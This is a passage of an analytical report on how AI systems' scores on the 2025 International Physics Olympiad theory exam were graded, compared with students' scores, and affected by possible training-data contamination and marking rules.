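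Yu and colleagues tested 30 models in the same month, without agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 22.7 points, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 with 22.3. An LLM judge, which is a language model that grades solutions against a marking scheme, gave each solution one score for the final answer and another for the steps, and the higher score counted. A model that found the right mass for the galaxy's bulge in B.2 would therefore get all 0.5 points even if it left out the formulas, which are worth 0.3 under the official scheme.

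Yu's group also made some questions more explicit. They stated the required unit for numerical answers and numbered the parts of compound questions so that a model was less likely to skip one. The exam was worth only 29.4 points in this version, so no model could have scored 30.

Gemini 2.5 Pro has three published scores for the same exam paper without an agent: 21.4 from the human experts who worked with Qiu and colleagues, 22.7 from the LLM judge, and 24.1 from the two medallists who graded for Zhao and colleagues. The highest and lowest differ by 2.7 points, more than the 2.1 points that Physics Supernova added to the model's score. The groups prepared the paper differently and graded different solutions, so a two-point gap between results from different groups isn't good evidence that one system is better.

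Other researchers trained models specifically for physics olympiads. According to Huang, one of these, P1, scored 21.2 points alone and 23.2 inside an agent called PhysicsMinions, again graded by an LLM. P1 can't accept images, so it had to guess or give up when a question depended on a figure. But a later version that accepts images scored only 22.1 with the same agent. Huang suspects that the figures were too hard for it, and that misreading a figure may be worse than not having one.

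In early 2026, Google reported a higher score of 87.7%, or 26.3 points, for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a system that spends extra computation on hard problems. Gemini itself judged the answers by comparing them with reference solutions. Google gave few other details, so it is unclear how much partial credit the score includes.

Huang reported the five perfect scores in March. The scores come from human grading, but Huang is the paper's only author and names no independent grader.

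Meta's Muse Spark scored lower on the same paper, with 82.6%, or 24.8 points, according to LLM Stats' undated leaderboard *IPhO 2025*. The graders were human and worked blind, which normally means that they didn't know which system had written a solution. Muse Spark ranks first on this leaderboard, but it is the only model listed.

| Source | System | Points out of 30 | Grader | Model older than the paper? |
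|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4 | Human experts | Yes |
| Qiu and colleagues | Physics Supernova (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 23.5 | Human experts | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7 (maximum 29.4) | LLM judge | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.1 | Two medallists | Yes |
| Huang, citing others | P1 with PhysicsMinions | 23.2 | LLM judge | No |
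| Huang, citing Google | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 26.3 | LLM judge | No |
| Huang | Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30 in each of five runs | Human | No |
| LLM Stats | Muse Spark | 24.8 | Human, blind | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.45 | LLM judge | No |

### How the agent reached 30 points

The model makes most of its mistakes on the clock problem. For each answer to that problem, Huang's agent merges four raw solutions, which are single unrevised attempts. This takes seven calls to the model, four to write the solutions and three to merge them.

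The raw solutions show why a single call was not reliable enough. Over the five runs, the model wrote 20 raw solutions to each sub-problem. In C.2, five of the 20 had the force pointing towards the centre instead of towards the stop. In C.3, five of the 20 went wrong at the first step, adding a minus sign while copying the correct formula from the model's own answer to C.2. In physics problems, a force proportional to distance usually pulls back towards the centre, as a spring does, and Huang suspects the model made these errors because it saw that pattern too often in training.

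These counts make it possible to estimate what the merging is worth. A model that made one attempt at each question would have a 75% chance of getting C.2 right and a 75% chance of then getting C.3 right, so it would get both right about 56% of the time. Now suppose that the agent merges two raw solutions, that their errors are independent, and that merging always keeps the right solution if there is one. The agent then fails at a sub-problem only if both raw solutions are wrong, which has a chance of 0.25 × 0.25, or one in 16. The chance of getting through both sub-problems is

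(15/16)² ≈ 88%.

That is close to Huang's rough estimate of a 90% chance of a perfect score on the clock problem with two raw solutions. With four, the agent fails a sub-problem only if all four are wrong, so its chance of getting both sub-problems right rises to (255/256)², or about 99%. One would then expect five perfect runs in a row, at least on these two sub-problems. The five runs alone would be weaker evidence of reliability, because an agent with only a 55% chance of full marks would still get them five times in a row about one time in twenty.

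The other two problems are easier for the model, so the agent uses only two raw solutions. But the model is bad at judging distances on figures by eye, so the agent handles measurements in four steps:

1. The model writes a solution without running any code.
2. A second prompt asks whether that solution uses a measurement from a figure and, if so, what it measures. If it doesn't, the solution stands.
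3. If it does, the agent opens a separate conversation that contains only the figure and a description of the quantities to measure. There the model either reads the figure directly or writes a Python program that finds the relevant object, and the agent keeps the median of three readings.
4. The model rewrites its solution with the new values.

The median matters because the program occasionally finds the wrong object. If three readings of a peak are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.40 megahertz, their average is 0.23, far from the true position, but their median is 0.15. The model can still read values directly because, when a point lies exactly on a grid line, it can read off the intended value, while the program may be 1% out.

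Huang prepared the text and figures by hand and corrected a graph that contradicted another figure. Huang thinks leaving out any one step of the preparation would lower the score by only a few points, but testing this would have meant grading many more solutions by hand. Huang turned off web search and Google's safety filters, the latter in case they flagged a word such as "force" as violent.

Huang also designed the agent with the exam and its solutions available. Huang used two raw solutions for some problems and four for another, depending on how hard the model had found each one. Huang argues that this saved money and did not fit the agent too closely to the exam, since using four throughout would not have made the results worse. That is a reasonable defence of this choice, but Huang describes the research paper's contribution as finding the combination of methods that gives a perfect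 score on these problems. A contestant can't plan an approach around questions seen in advance. The fairest test would be to run the agent unchanged on an exam that nobody had seen when it was built.

### The same model without an agent

Huang did not report a score for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by itself, so it is hard to tell how many of the 30 points came from the agent. Zhao and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro without an agent and reported 29.45 points, slightly more than Tong Pengyu's 29.2. Among the other thirteen models in their main comparison, the highest score was 26.52, by Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the lowest was 18.92.

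The study covers thirteen competitions in physics, chemistry and biology. Software and language models convert the official documents into text, and olympiad medallists check the questions, descriptions of figures, answers and points. The models then answer one sub-problem at a time. If a response is empty or incomplete, the researchers ask again up to five times and keep the first valid answer, without correcting it if it is wrong.

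On the 2025 physics paper, the models received text descriptions of the figures instead of images, with enough detail to solve the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore did not have to read the radio spectrum or the rotation curve, which is the kind of task Huang built the measuring procedure for. Its score of 29.45 is good evidence about its physics and algebra, but not about its ability to read a graph.

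The grader was an LLM that received the official answer, the full solution and the marking scheme, and had to give evidence for the points it awarded. The researchers adjusted the grader until its totals came within a point of the medallists' totals. They did this with two Google models, one of which was Gemini 3.1 Pro itself.

In the same study's smaller comparison of four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 27.30, compared with 29.45 elsewhere in the study on the same paper with the same arrangement of questions. GPT-5.5 scored 25.63 rather than 22.08, so Gemini's lead was 1.7 points rather than 7.4. The other two models' scores changed by less than a point. The study includes repeated runs for the 2026 paper but not for this one, so there is no good way to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

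If Gemini 3.1 Pro typically scores between 27.30 and 29.45 points by itself, the agent adds roughly half a point to three points. This estimate is uncertain because Huang's agent worked from the figures and had a human grader, but it suggests that most of the improvement since Physics Supernova came from the newer model. Huang similarly says that no procedure can produce full marks if the underlying model misunderstands a principle the problem requires.

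### Scores on other olympiad papers

Six of the fourteen models that Zhao and colleagues tested on the 2026 theory exam have since come close to full marks, each scoring 29.75. For this exam, the models that accept images received the original pages, so they had to read the figures themselves.

Huawei also announced a score for its assistant, Celia, on the 2026 paper. Qianlong's *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026), a news article that also promotes Huawei's app, reports a score of 28.6 points. It says Celia officially took part in the competition, was given the same problems as the contestants and was marked to the official standards. It quotes the IPhO Secretariat as calling the result "a historic milestone".

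The Secretariat's statement is better evidence that Celia took part than a company's word alone. But the article doesn't explain who marked the solutions, whether Celia had the same five hours as the students, or how many attempts it was allowed. The article describes Celia as a system that checks each step, goes back when it finds a contradiction, and has strong tools for symbolic algebra. Its score therefore belongs with the agents' scores rather than those of models working alone.

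Some models have scored full or nearly full marks on national olympiad papers. Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash the full 150 points each on the 2026 USA Physics Olympiad, which is used in choosing the American team. Huang also mentions an agent built from Gemini 2.5 Pro that scored nearly full marks on the theory paper of the Chinese Physics Olympiad.

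Full marks on one olympiad don't guarantee a high score on another. GLM-5.1, which had a perfect score on the American olympiad, got only 8.2 out of 30 on the 2025 European Physics Olympiad, where the best model in the same study scored 23.6. GLM-5.1 had scored 28.4 out of 30 on that year's Asian olympiad, so its European result can't be due to a general weakness at international exams.

### Could the models have seen the paper before?

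Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. It matters here because the organisers publish the problems after the competition, and other websites publish the official solutions. A model trained on those solutions may be able to get full marks without being able to solve the problems unaided, as could a student who had studied them beforehand.

Contestants sat the 2025 theory paper on 21 July. Google had released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June, so the model could not have learned from the paper unless Google updated the model later. The scores between 21.4 and 24.1 all came from this model, including the 23.5 for Physics Supernova. Every score above 25 came from a model released after the exam.

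Zhao and colleagues write in one place that all five models graded by their medallists were released before the competition. That is wrong for at least GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Elsewhere in the study, they identify only Gemini 2.5 Pro as having been released before the competition.

The case of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is less clear. Google released the model on 19 February 2026, seven months after the exam, but gives its knowledge cutoff as January 2025, six months before the exam. Huang explains why this cutoff doesn't rule out contamination.

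Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns from an enormous amount of text, including much of the web. In post-training, it learns from a smaller amount of carefully chosen material, often by attempting problems and receiving a reward for good solutions. Pre-training is so expensive that developers commonly base several releases on one pre-trained model. The term "knowledge cutoff" has no public definition, but most people take it to mean the last day on which the developer collected pre-training data. Google could therefore have used the 2025 paper in post-training without contradicting its stated cutoff. Olympiad problems would suit that stage well because they are difficult and come with solutions that a developer can use to check the model's answers.

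A model with web access can also look up a solution during the test. Huang prevented this by turning off search. Deep Think was available in the Gemini app, which as far as Huang knew had no way to turn search off, so Huang did not rerun Google's test for comparison.

Huang infers from Google's release notes that Deep Think runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro too. If so, both systems carry the same risk of contamination. Prior exposure could have raised both scores, but it would not easily explain why one system scored 30 points and the other 26.3. The different graders could explain some of the gap.

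The sign errors in the raw solutions are some evidence against simple memorisation, because a model that could reproduce the official solution to C.2 would not get the direction of the force wrong a quarter of the time. But the model might still have benefited from having seen the problem. It might, for example, have learned which quantities to compare and then made its usual mistake with the sign.

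Zhao and colleagues looked for memorised answers more directly. They changed the numbers in questions but kept the structure, and gave the new versions to three models, four times each. The models' answers matched the new numbers in 69 of 72 trials and never matched the original answer. When the researchers left out the question altogether, the models did not produce the original answer in any of 72 trials.

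In B.2, such a test could detect a model that had memorised only the final number, but not one that had learned the method from the official solution. The official solution uses a speed of 20 kilometres per second and gets a mass of 1.9 × 10³⁹ kilograms. At 25 kilometres per second and the same distance, the mass would be 2.9 × 10³⁹ kilograms. The first model would still answer 1.9 × 10³⁹, but the second would put the new speed into M = v²r/G and get the right answer, as would a model that had worked out the method for itself.

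The test can therefore rule out the crudest kind of memorisation but not contamination in general, as the researchers acknowledge. It would be especially uninformative for the clock problem, because the main difficulty there is understanding how the machine behaves, and the official method would still work with new densities and cross-sections. A more demanding test would be to change the machine so that the pull acts in the other direction, and check whether the model's solution accounts for the change.

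Several of the fourteen models in the study scored nearly full marks on the 2026 exam paper. All fourteen have release dates before July 2026, when contestants sat that paper, so contamination is a less likely explanation for these scores than for those on the 2025 paper, which had been public for months before most of the models appeared. Zhao and colleagues still don't treat the release dates as proof that the models hadn't seen the problems, because a company can update a model without changing its name, and they don't know exactly when the versions they tested became available or when their training ended.

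Researchers can also write problems and keep them private until they have tested the models. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the summary of TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the research literature and write code, got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of less than three dollars per problem. These problems are much harder than those at the IPhO, so a system that can solve them probably wouldn't need to have seen an olympiad paper to solve it. But GPT-6 Astra is newer than the model in Huang's agent, so its result doesn't show whether that model had seen the 2025 paper.

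## Which human score is comparable with an AI's theory score?

IPhO medals depend on the total score, so researchers who say a model performed at gold-medal level have had to choose a theory score to represent gold, and they have chosen different scores.

The choice matters because the best students in theory are often not the best overall. The top theory scorer did not win the olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025, according to the IPhO minutes for the first three years and Chandler for the last. The individual scores in IPhO Unofficial's *46th IPHO 2015* show that the two rankings can differ widely. Two students tied for 14th place in theory that year with 28.7 points. One added 13.6 points in the experiments, finished 35th and won gold. The other added 9.1 and finished 66th, more than 4 points short of the gold threshold, which was 42.2 according to *Philippines returns to the International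 Physics Olympiad and wins two awards* (2022) by the Philippine physics society, Samahang Pisika ng Pilipinas. A third student scored only 23.8 in theory but reached the threshold exactly with 18.4 in the experiments.

### Four theory thresholds for 2025

Qiu and colleagues give 19.4 points as the lowest theory score of any gold medallist in 2025. Yu and colleagues use the same rule but get 19.7, and neither group explains the difference. Though small, it changes the medal for a model called MiniMax M2.7, which scored 19.64 in tests by Zhao and colleagues. That score would earn gold with a cutoff of 19.4 but silver with 19.7.

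A model that reaches this threshold has matched at least the gold medallist with the lowest theory score, who must have made up for it in the experiments. In 2015 that score was 23.8. By my count of the published scores, 75 students scored at least that high in theory, and 37 of them did not win gold.

The rule gives even stranger results for lower medals. For 2024, Yu and colleagues set the bronze threshold at 3.6 points out of 30. The official bronze threshold that year was a total of 12.49, so the student with 3.6 in theory must have earned almost 9 points in the experiments. A model with the same theory score would count as a bronze medallist with only 12% of the theory marks.

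A second rule is to rank everyone by theory score and give gold to as many students as actually won it. There were 37 golds in 2025, and Qiu and colleagues put the 37th-best theory score at 20.8. With only the 33 golds that the statutes prescribe, the threshold would be between 20.8 and 21.4. This rule is the closest equivalent to a gold medal for theory alone, because it holds a model to the threshold students would have faced if there were no experiments. It is also stricter than the first rule, by 1.4 points in 2025 and by 3.1 in 2015, when the 38th-best theory score was 26.9.

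Zhao and colleagues use 23.4 points as their gold reference and describe their references only as "theory-score aggregates from the official rankings". The figure can't be the lowest score of a gold medallist, since half of them had 22.8 or less. It could be their average, which a few very high scores would pull a little above the median. Averages would also fit the study's silver and bronze references, which are more than 4 points above the minimums that Yu's group found. If 23.4 is the average, a model with that score did about as well in theory as an average gold medallist. That is a useful comparison, but 23.4 is a poor threshold for gold because more than half of the gold medallists scored below it.

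| Source | Rule for gold | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Medal for 22 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Lowest theory score of a gold medallist | 19.4 | – | – | Gold |
| Yu and colleagues | Lowest theory score of a gold medallist | 19.7 | 12.1 | 7.2 | Gold |
| Qiu and colleagues | 37th-best theory score | 20.8 | – | – | Gold |
| Zhao and colleagues | Not stated, possibly an average | 23.4 | 17.0 | 11.5 | Silver |

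GPT-5's medal has already depended on the choice of threshold. It scored 22.3 with Yu's LLM judge, which earned gold in that study, and 21.8 with the two medallists who graded for Zhao and colleagues, which earned silver in theirs. Either score would be gold by Yu's threshold and silver by the one Zhao and colleagues used. The choice makes no difference for a model with 30 points.

"Gold" can mean different things even within one study. Yu and colleagues credit Gemini 2.5 Pro with 12 gold medals in 13 contests. Two of the 13 are exam papers from F=MA, an American mechanics test that awards no medals. Four others are from a regional competition in southern China, and their thresholds are based only on the scores of contestants from Hong Kong, because the organisers publish no others.

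### Full marks in theory and none in the experiments

One could also use the official thresholds and give the model zero for the experiments, instead of constructing a theory threshold. Yu and colleagues do this for the Nordic-Baltic Physics Olympiad, which puts theory and experiment in one 72-point paper. In 2025 models could earn only 43.5 of those points, but the best one scored 34.1, above the gold threshold of 28.6.

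At the IPhO, a system with 30 points in theory and none in the experiments has a total of 30 out of 50. The medal for that total depends on the year:

| Year | Gold threshold out of 50 | Result for a total of 30 | Experimental points needed for gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42.2 | 126th place | 12.2 |
| 2019 | 27.2 | Gold | 0 |
| 2022 | 23.70 | Gold | 0 |
| 2023 | 35.6 | Silver | 5.6 |
| 2024 | 33.92 | Silver | 3.92 |

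The 2022 olympiad moved online at short notice but kept its usual 50-point scale. Samahang Pisika ng Pilipinas gives the gold threshold as 23.7 out of 50 and lists the usual three theory problems along with two experimental ones. The society called them the hardest set of IPhO problems ever. The previous lowest gold threshold was 27.2, in 2019.

The gold threshold in 2025 was at most 39.4 points, so a system with full marks in theory would have needed at most 9.4 points in the experiments to win gold.

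Giving a model zero for experiments it never attempted is harsh. But in 2022 the contestants did simulated experiments on personal computers, according to IPhO 2022's *What is IPhO?* (2022), so a system that can operate software could in principle attempt that whole olympiad and earn a total score covering both theory and experiment.

A perfect theory score is therefore not always enough for a gold medal, so a theory score alone doesn't justify the phrase "gold-medal performance at the IPhO". "A theory score that would have ranked among the top 37" is clumsier but accurate. Zhao and colleagues write of "medal-equivalent rubric scores", which at least doesn't suggest that the model won a medal.

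### Coming 14th without competing

Qiu and colleagues rank Physics Supernova 14th among the 406 contestants for its average theory score of 23.5, but that doesn't mean it would have come 14th in the olympiad. In 2015, the two students who tied for 14th in theory with 28.7 points came 35th and 66th overall.

Ranking an AI by its average score also hides how much its rank could change from one attempt to the next. A student takes the paper once, but Physics Supernova took it five times, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A run one standard deviation below its average would score 22.7. Yu and colleagues found that 21 of the gold medallists scored more than that, so the run would rank 22nd at best. Gemini 2.5 Pro without the agent ranks 30th, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A run one standard deviation below its average would score 20.3, which is outside the top 37.

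Averaging is still better than reporting the best run, because it estimates what the system usually scores. But the rank should come with a range. "Usually between about 10th and 25th" would probably be more accurate than "14th", though less impressive.

Contestants also have only five hours, and some lose marks on questions they could have answered with more time. Qiu and colleagues mention no time limit for their agent. A five-hour limit might not lower a model's score much, since models write quickly. It also wouldn't make the comparison fair, because a developer can run many attempts at once without taking longer.

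The nearest human equivalent of Huang's agent, which merges four solutions, might be four students who work separately and then agree on an answer. There are no IPhO scores for such a team. Zhao and colleagues think that systems with tools, web search or a separate checker belong in a separate category, because their scores also depend on how well someone combined the parts.

Each country can send only five students, so the 406 contestants are also not the 406 best young physicists in the world. All five Chinese contestants in 2015 finished 18th or better, and China's sixth-best student would very probably have won a medal. Without the limit, a few countries would probably take many more of the top places, and a score that now ranks 14th would rank lower. The limit also makes room for students from countries with little olympiad training. A system that ranks 14th is in the top 3.5% of these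 contestants, but that percentage doesn't apply to any obvious larger population.

### Why compare models with students at all?

The main argument for human scores is that they show how hard an exam was. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the best model scored 72.1 out of 100 on the 2025 Pan Pearl River Delta mechanics test, where the best published student score was 62. On that year's F=MA, the best model scored 22.8 out of 25 (91%), but the best student had full marks. Without the students' scores, one would probably conclude, wrongly, that the F=MA result was more unusual.

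Human scores are also public, at least for the medallists, so other researchers can check a comparison. The reference group is similar every year. Most readers have some idea of how good olympiad students are, but few could interpret a score of 23.5 points on a test that only language models have taken.

That familiarity can also mislead, because we expect a student who does very well on a hard problem to do well on easier ones, and a gold medallist to be competent with laboratory equipment. Neither has to be true of a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 30th overall, but that rank doesn't show how its results varied by problem. It averaged 5.3 points on the clock problem, which was enough for the top tenth of contestants, but fell just short of the top tenth on both of the easier problems, with 8.46 and 7.66 points.

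Human scores are least useful for comparing AI scores above the best contestant's. Physics Supernova ranks 16 places above Gemini 2.5 Pro alone in the 2025 ranking. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's 29.45 in the study by Zhao and colleagues and the 30 scored by Huang's agent both rank first, so we can't tell from the students' results whether the difference between them is large or small.

The significance of ranking first also depends on the paper. In 2015, a theory score of 29.2 earned only joint eighth place, and the winner, Taehyoung Kim of South Korea, scored all 30 points, so a system with full marks would have tied with Kim. On the 2025 paper, a system with full marks beats every contestant, but that may only be because the paper was harder or too long for anyone to finish without a mistake.

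## Where do rules for marking students fail for model solutions?

Examiners write marking rules for students, who work with a pen, run short of time and know that written steps earn points. Language models work differently, so under the same rules, a model can get more or fewer points than a student would for equivalent work. The difference is often only a few tenths of a point, which hardly matters for a model with 22 points, but losing even one tenth rules out a perfect score.

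There are many places to lose one. Qiu and colleagues give the number of separately marked lines in each part of the 2025 theory paper, and the total is 205. Imagine a solver who understands all the physics but forgets to write down one line in a hundred. This solver would lose about 0.3 points on average, and the chance of earning every line would be

0.99²⁰⁵ ≈ 13%.

Under a literal reading of the scheme, full marks therefore require almost flawless presentation as well as correct physics.

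### Steps that never reach the page

The general rules in the marking scheme of IPhO (2022) give no marks for a formula without working, even if it is completely correct, unless the contestant could have derived it without paper. IOAA (2023), the general marking scheme of the International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics, takes off half the marks for a correct answer without a detailed calculation. Both rules make sense for students. Few can do a page of algebra in their heads, so a student who writes only a correct formula may have guessed or remembered it.

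This test is harder to apply to a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview works through a problem in an internal chain of thought before it writes its answer, and the marker reads only the answer. A missing step may be one the model carried out beforehand or one it never took. Nobody knows what would be equivalent to "without paper" for a model.

Huang instructed the agent to present its solutions in as much detail as possible, which made skipped steps much rarer but did not eliminate them. Huang then forgave missing steps that were minor enough for an expert to fill in easily.

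Sub-problem A.4 of *Hydrogen and galaxies* shows how small such a gap can be. Contestants treat the proton as a current circling the electron and calculate the current's magnetic field. The IPhO scheme gives 0.1 points for the time of one orbit, T = 2πr/v, and 0.2 for the current, e/T. A solver who goes straight to the current, ev/(2πr), must have used the orbit time but has not written it down. A literal marker would deduct 0.1 points, though many examiners probably would not.

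Huang admits that the rule is "a bit subjective" but expects that most physics professors would not penalise any of the agent's final solutions. That may well be right for gaps like the one in A.4, but the rule is looser than the 2022 rule because an expert can fill in much more than a contestant can do mentally. The instruction to write everything down seems fair, since contestants learn to do the same in training. Zhao and colleagues also tell their models to show enough reasoning for the grader to identify the steps that earn partial credit.

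For some sub-problems, the agent used a very different method from the official one. Huang was stricter about gaps in these solutions and gave full points only if an expert could verify them without filling any in. The 2022 hosts made such marking easier for a question about the magnetic field near the end of a long chain of magnetic balls by writing out five solutions, each with its own list of points. The 2025 scheme for *Hydrogen and galaxies* has a single list for each sub-problem, so a marker has to judge an unusual solution as a whole.

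### Points for something the question does not request

Students can reasonably assume that a complete, correct answer will get full marks. D.4 of *Hydrogen and galaxies*, worth 0.9 points, is an exception.

The sub-problem is about MOND, the alternative to Newton's second law with which the problem ends. Suppose a body would have acceleration g under Newton's law. In MOND its acceleration a satisfies

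a² / (a + a₀) = g,

where a₀ is a very small constant, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. Contestants have to find the speed v of a circular orbit at every distance r from the centre of a uniform ball of mass M. Outside the ball, g is GM/r² and a is v²/r. Substituting these gives

v⁴ − (GM/r)v² − a₀GM = 0.

This is a quadratic equation for v², and its positive solution is

v² = GM/2r + √((GM/2r)² + a₀GM).

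Inside the ball, g is proportional to r, and the same steps lead to a second formula. Together, the two formulas give the speed at every distance, which is the complete answer to the question.

But according to Huang, the marking scheme gives 0.1 points for finding how the speed behaves at very large distances and another 0.1 for how it behaves near the centre. Each takes about one more line. Far from the ball, the terms containing r become negligible and the speed approaches a constant, (a₀GM)^(1/4). Near the centre, the speed falls to zero in proportion to r^(3/4).

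All five of the agent's solutions had the correct formulas but did "not always" include these limits. Huang deducted nothing, because the question doesn't ask for them. A marker who applied the scheme literally would take off 0.1 points for each missing limit. The runs would score between 29.8 and 30, with at most four of the five perfect and an average between 29.8 and 29.98. Every run would still beat Tong Pengyu's 29.2.

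The rest of the exam paper supports Huang's reading. B.3 explicitly asks contestants to simplify another formula for the speed at small and large distances, and the scheme gives 0.2 points for each. The examiners could evidently ask for limits when they wanted them. The best counterargument is that D.4 begins "Considering relevant cases", which a contestant might take as a hint to give limits, but the obvious cases are the inside and the outside of the ball.

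A student who left out the limits could have lost the same 0.2 points and would have needed a team leader to argue for the points at moderation. Huang made the argument a leader might have made, but no examiner was there to dispute it. Marking this way is a fair judgement of the agent's physics, but it is slightly generous when comparing the agent with Tong, who may have lost points on similar lines.

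### Drawings in words

Huang lists three sub-problems in the 2025 paper that require a graph or diagram: C.5 of *Hydrogen and galaxies*, and B.1 and C.3 of the clock problem. Huang gave the points if a student could reconstruct the intended figure from the agent's description without ambiguity.

In C.5, contestants mark the positions of three sources of radio waves on a map of the galaxy. They know that the telescope pointed 30° from the centre of the galaxy, as seen from the Sun, and they have already calculated how far each source is from the centre. The scheme gives 0.1 points for drawing the line of sight, 0.2 for three circles round the centre and 0.2 for the places where the line crosses them. The last 0.1 is for explaining what one could learn by repeating the measurement in other directions.

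A description can contain all of this. If the Sun is one unit from the centre, the circles have radii of 0.95, 0.78 and 0.67. The line crosses each circle twice, and the official solution uses the nearer crossings, which lie 0.06, 0.27 and 0.42 units from the Sun. Anyone with a ruler and a protractor could plot the sources from these numbers. Supplying them shows as much understanding of the geometry as drawing the map does, so it seems right to give the model the points.

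A written description is a less even substitute for a drawing when the shape of a curve matters. In a 2022 problem, contestants sketched three magnetic field lines around a magnet near an iron-like plate, for one point in total. Markers deducted 0.1 points for faults such as a line that did not enter the plate at a right angle or did not form a closed loop. A model can avoid both deductions by writing that the line enters at a right angle and closes on itself, while a student who knows this may still draw it badly. A description can also leave out parts of the shape that a drawing would have to show, and a sympathetic marker may assume those parts are correct.

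The medallists who graded for Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-5 credit for some unambiguous descriptions of drawings in physics. Their grading in chemistry followed the same rule as Huang's. They often gave no points for vague descriptions of a molecule, even if the relevant terms were there, because they could not work out which molecule the model meant.

Yu and colleagues instead removed drawings from the exam, so their version of the 2025 paper was out of 29.4 points rather than 30. The 0.6-point difference equals the value of C.5, although Huang counts two more sub-problems with drawings.

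A model that can write and run code could also produce a real figure with a plotting program. A marker could then grade it as they would a student's, at least for faults visible on the page.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Yu and colleagues count the higher of the answer score and the step score. They say this follows "human grading conventions", under which a correct answer earns full credit and a wrong one can still earn points for its steps.

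The convention that Yu and colleagues describe is one of several that olympiads use. The 2023 IPhO scheme for a problem about particles in soil follows it, awarding the points for the final formulas and only "partial points" for the steps before them. But the 2022 rules are close to the opposite, since a correct formula without a derivation normally earns nothing. The astronomy olympiad gives no points for a correct answer that rests on a wrong physical concept.

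The 2022 paper contains a good example of what can go wrong. A disc-shaped magnet lies in a narrow gap between two iron-like plates, and contestants have to calculate the force on one plate. One official solution uses energy:

1. The magnetic field in the gap has energy k/h, where h is the width of the gap and k is a constant.
2. The magnet itself has energy −2k/h because it sits in this field.
3. The total energy is therefore −k/h, which rises as the gap widens, so the plates attract each other.
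4. The size of the force is k/h², or about 210 newtons.

Suppose a solver forgets the second step. The total energy is then k/h, which falls as the gap widens, so the plates appear to repel each other. But the size of the force is still k/h², or 210 newtons. The examiners foresaw this mistake. A contestant who makes it gets no points for the last four lines of the scheme, including the line for the numerical value, and scores 1.0 out of 1.5.

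A grader that compared only the number with the official answer would give the same solution 1.5 points. The step score would be at most 1.0, so taking the higher of the two scores would add at least half a point to a solution in which the plates push each other apart.

Huang objects to the rule for this reason, citing research in which language models frequently reached correct answers in mathematics through incorrect reasoning. Huang says only that the same could happen in physics, without giving a rate. The 2022 examiners anticipated it in students' work more than once. In the problem about the chain of magnetic balls, for example, they warned that a contestant who ignores a change of sign in an integral can still get the right field because the extra parts cancel.

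There is also a good argument for the rule. A model that solves a problem by an unofficial method may not write down the listed steps, so its step score will be too low even if its reasoning is sound, and the answer score corrects this.

Yu and colleagues publish one example in which a human expert marked the same solutions to the 2024 IPhO exam. In part A of the second problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 5.2 points for its answers and 4.7 for its steps, so the rule of taking the higher score raised its mark by half a point, to the 5.2 that the expert gave. Applying the rule to each of the exam's six parts gives a total of 25.1 points, compared with 24.6 for steps alone and 24.8 from the expert. The rule doesn't change Claude 4 Sonnet's marks, because its step score was at least as high as its answer score in every part. The gain could be somewhat larger when the rule is applied to each sub-problem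 separately, but this example shows no sign of serious inflation.

The rule is biased toward high scores. If one of the two scores is too low, the other can replace it, but a score that is too high always stands. In part B of the first problem, Gemini's step score was 1.6 points above the expert's mark, and the higher score stood.

Under this rule, a system could earn full marks by getting every final answer right, whatever the quality of its derivations. Huang's 30 points do not depend on the rule, and neither do the scores from Qiu and colleagues, whose experts added up the marks for individual lines.

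### Fluent work on the wrong machine

A marking scheme that awards points for small steps is based on the assumption that a student who writes the right equation in the right place has understood something. Models can earn points for writing familiar laws much more easily than students, because they can produce pages of tidy equations whether or not they fit the problem.

The medallists' notes for Zhao and colleagues describe several of GPT-5's early answers on the 2025 paper as essentially perfect. But its equations for C.1 and C.2 of the clock problem earned no marks, partly because it had not worked through the separate cases that the clock requires. Zhao and colleagues call the result "a plausible derivation of the wrong problem".

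The marking worked here because the graders knew the problem well enough to see that GPT-5's equations did not describe the clock, so they gave it nothing for fluency. A less attentive marker might have given it a few tenths of a point for familiar expressions.

Sign errors are a harder case. Under the astronomy olympiad's rules, a student loses 20% of the marks for that part of the question for a minor mistake, such as a wrong sign, and all of them for a wrong physical concept. In C.2 of the clock problem, a wrong sign reverses the pull of the cables. A marker applying those rules could give 0.8 points by treating this as a minor mistake, or zero by treating it as a wrong physical concept. Huang takes the second view and says the error would be penalised severely.

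A marker can look for clues in the rest of a student's script. If a sketch shows the force pointing outwards, the minus sign was probably a slip. With a model, the marker can also run the same question again. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview usually got the sign in C.2 right, so it could evidently work out the direction. But ordinary carelessness doesn't explain its errors, because Huang saw the model lose a constant while copying one of its own results only once in all the runs, far less often than it got the sign wrong. The sign errors look like a habit that sometimes overrides a correct derivation. Neither 0.8 nor zero describes this well, because a marker who gives either mark assumes that a single script shows what the solver understands.

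An average partial score can be misleading in a similar way, because a mix of full marks and zeros can produce the same average as consistent partial credit. Physics Supernova averaged 3.6 out of 6.7 points for the sliding block. Qiu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.79 points, so each run must have earned something near half the points, as a student who got partway through would. If it had understood the machine completely in about half its runs and not at all in the others, the standard deviation would have been more than 3 points.

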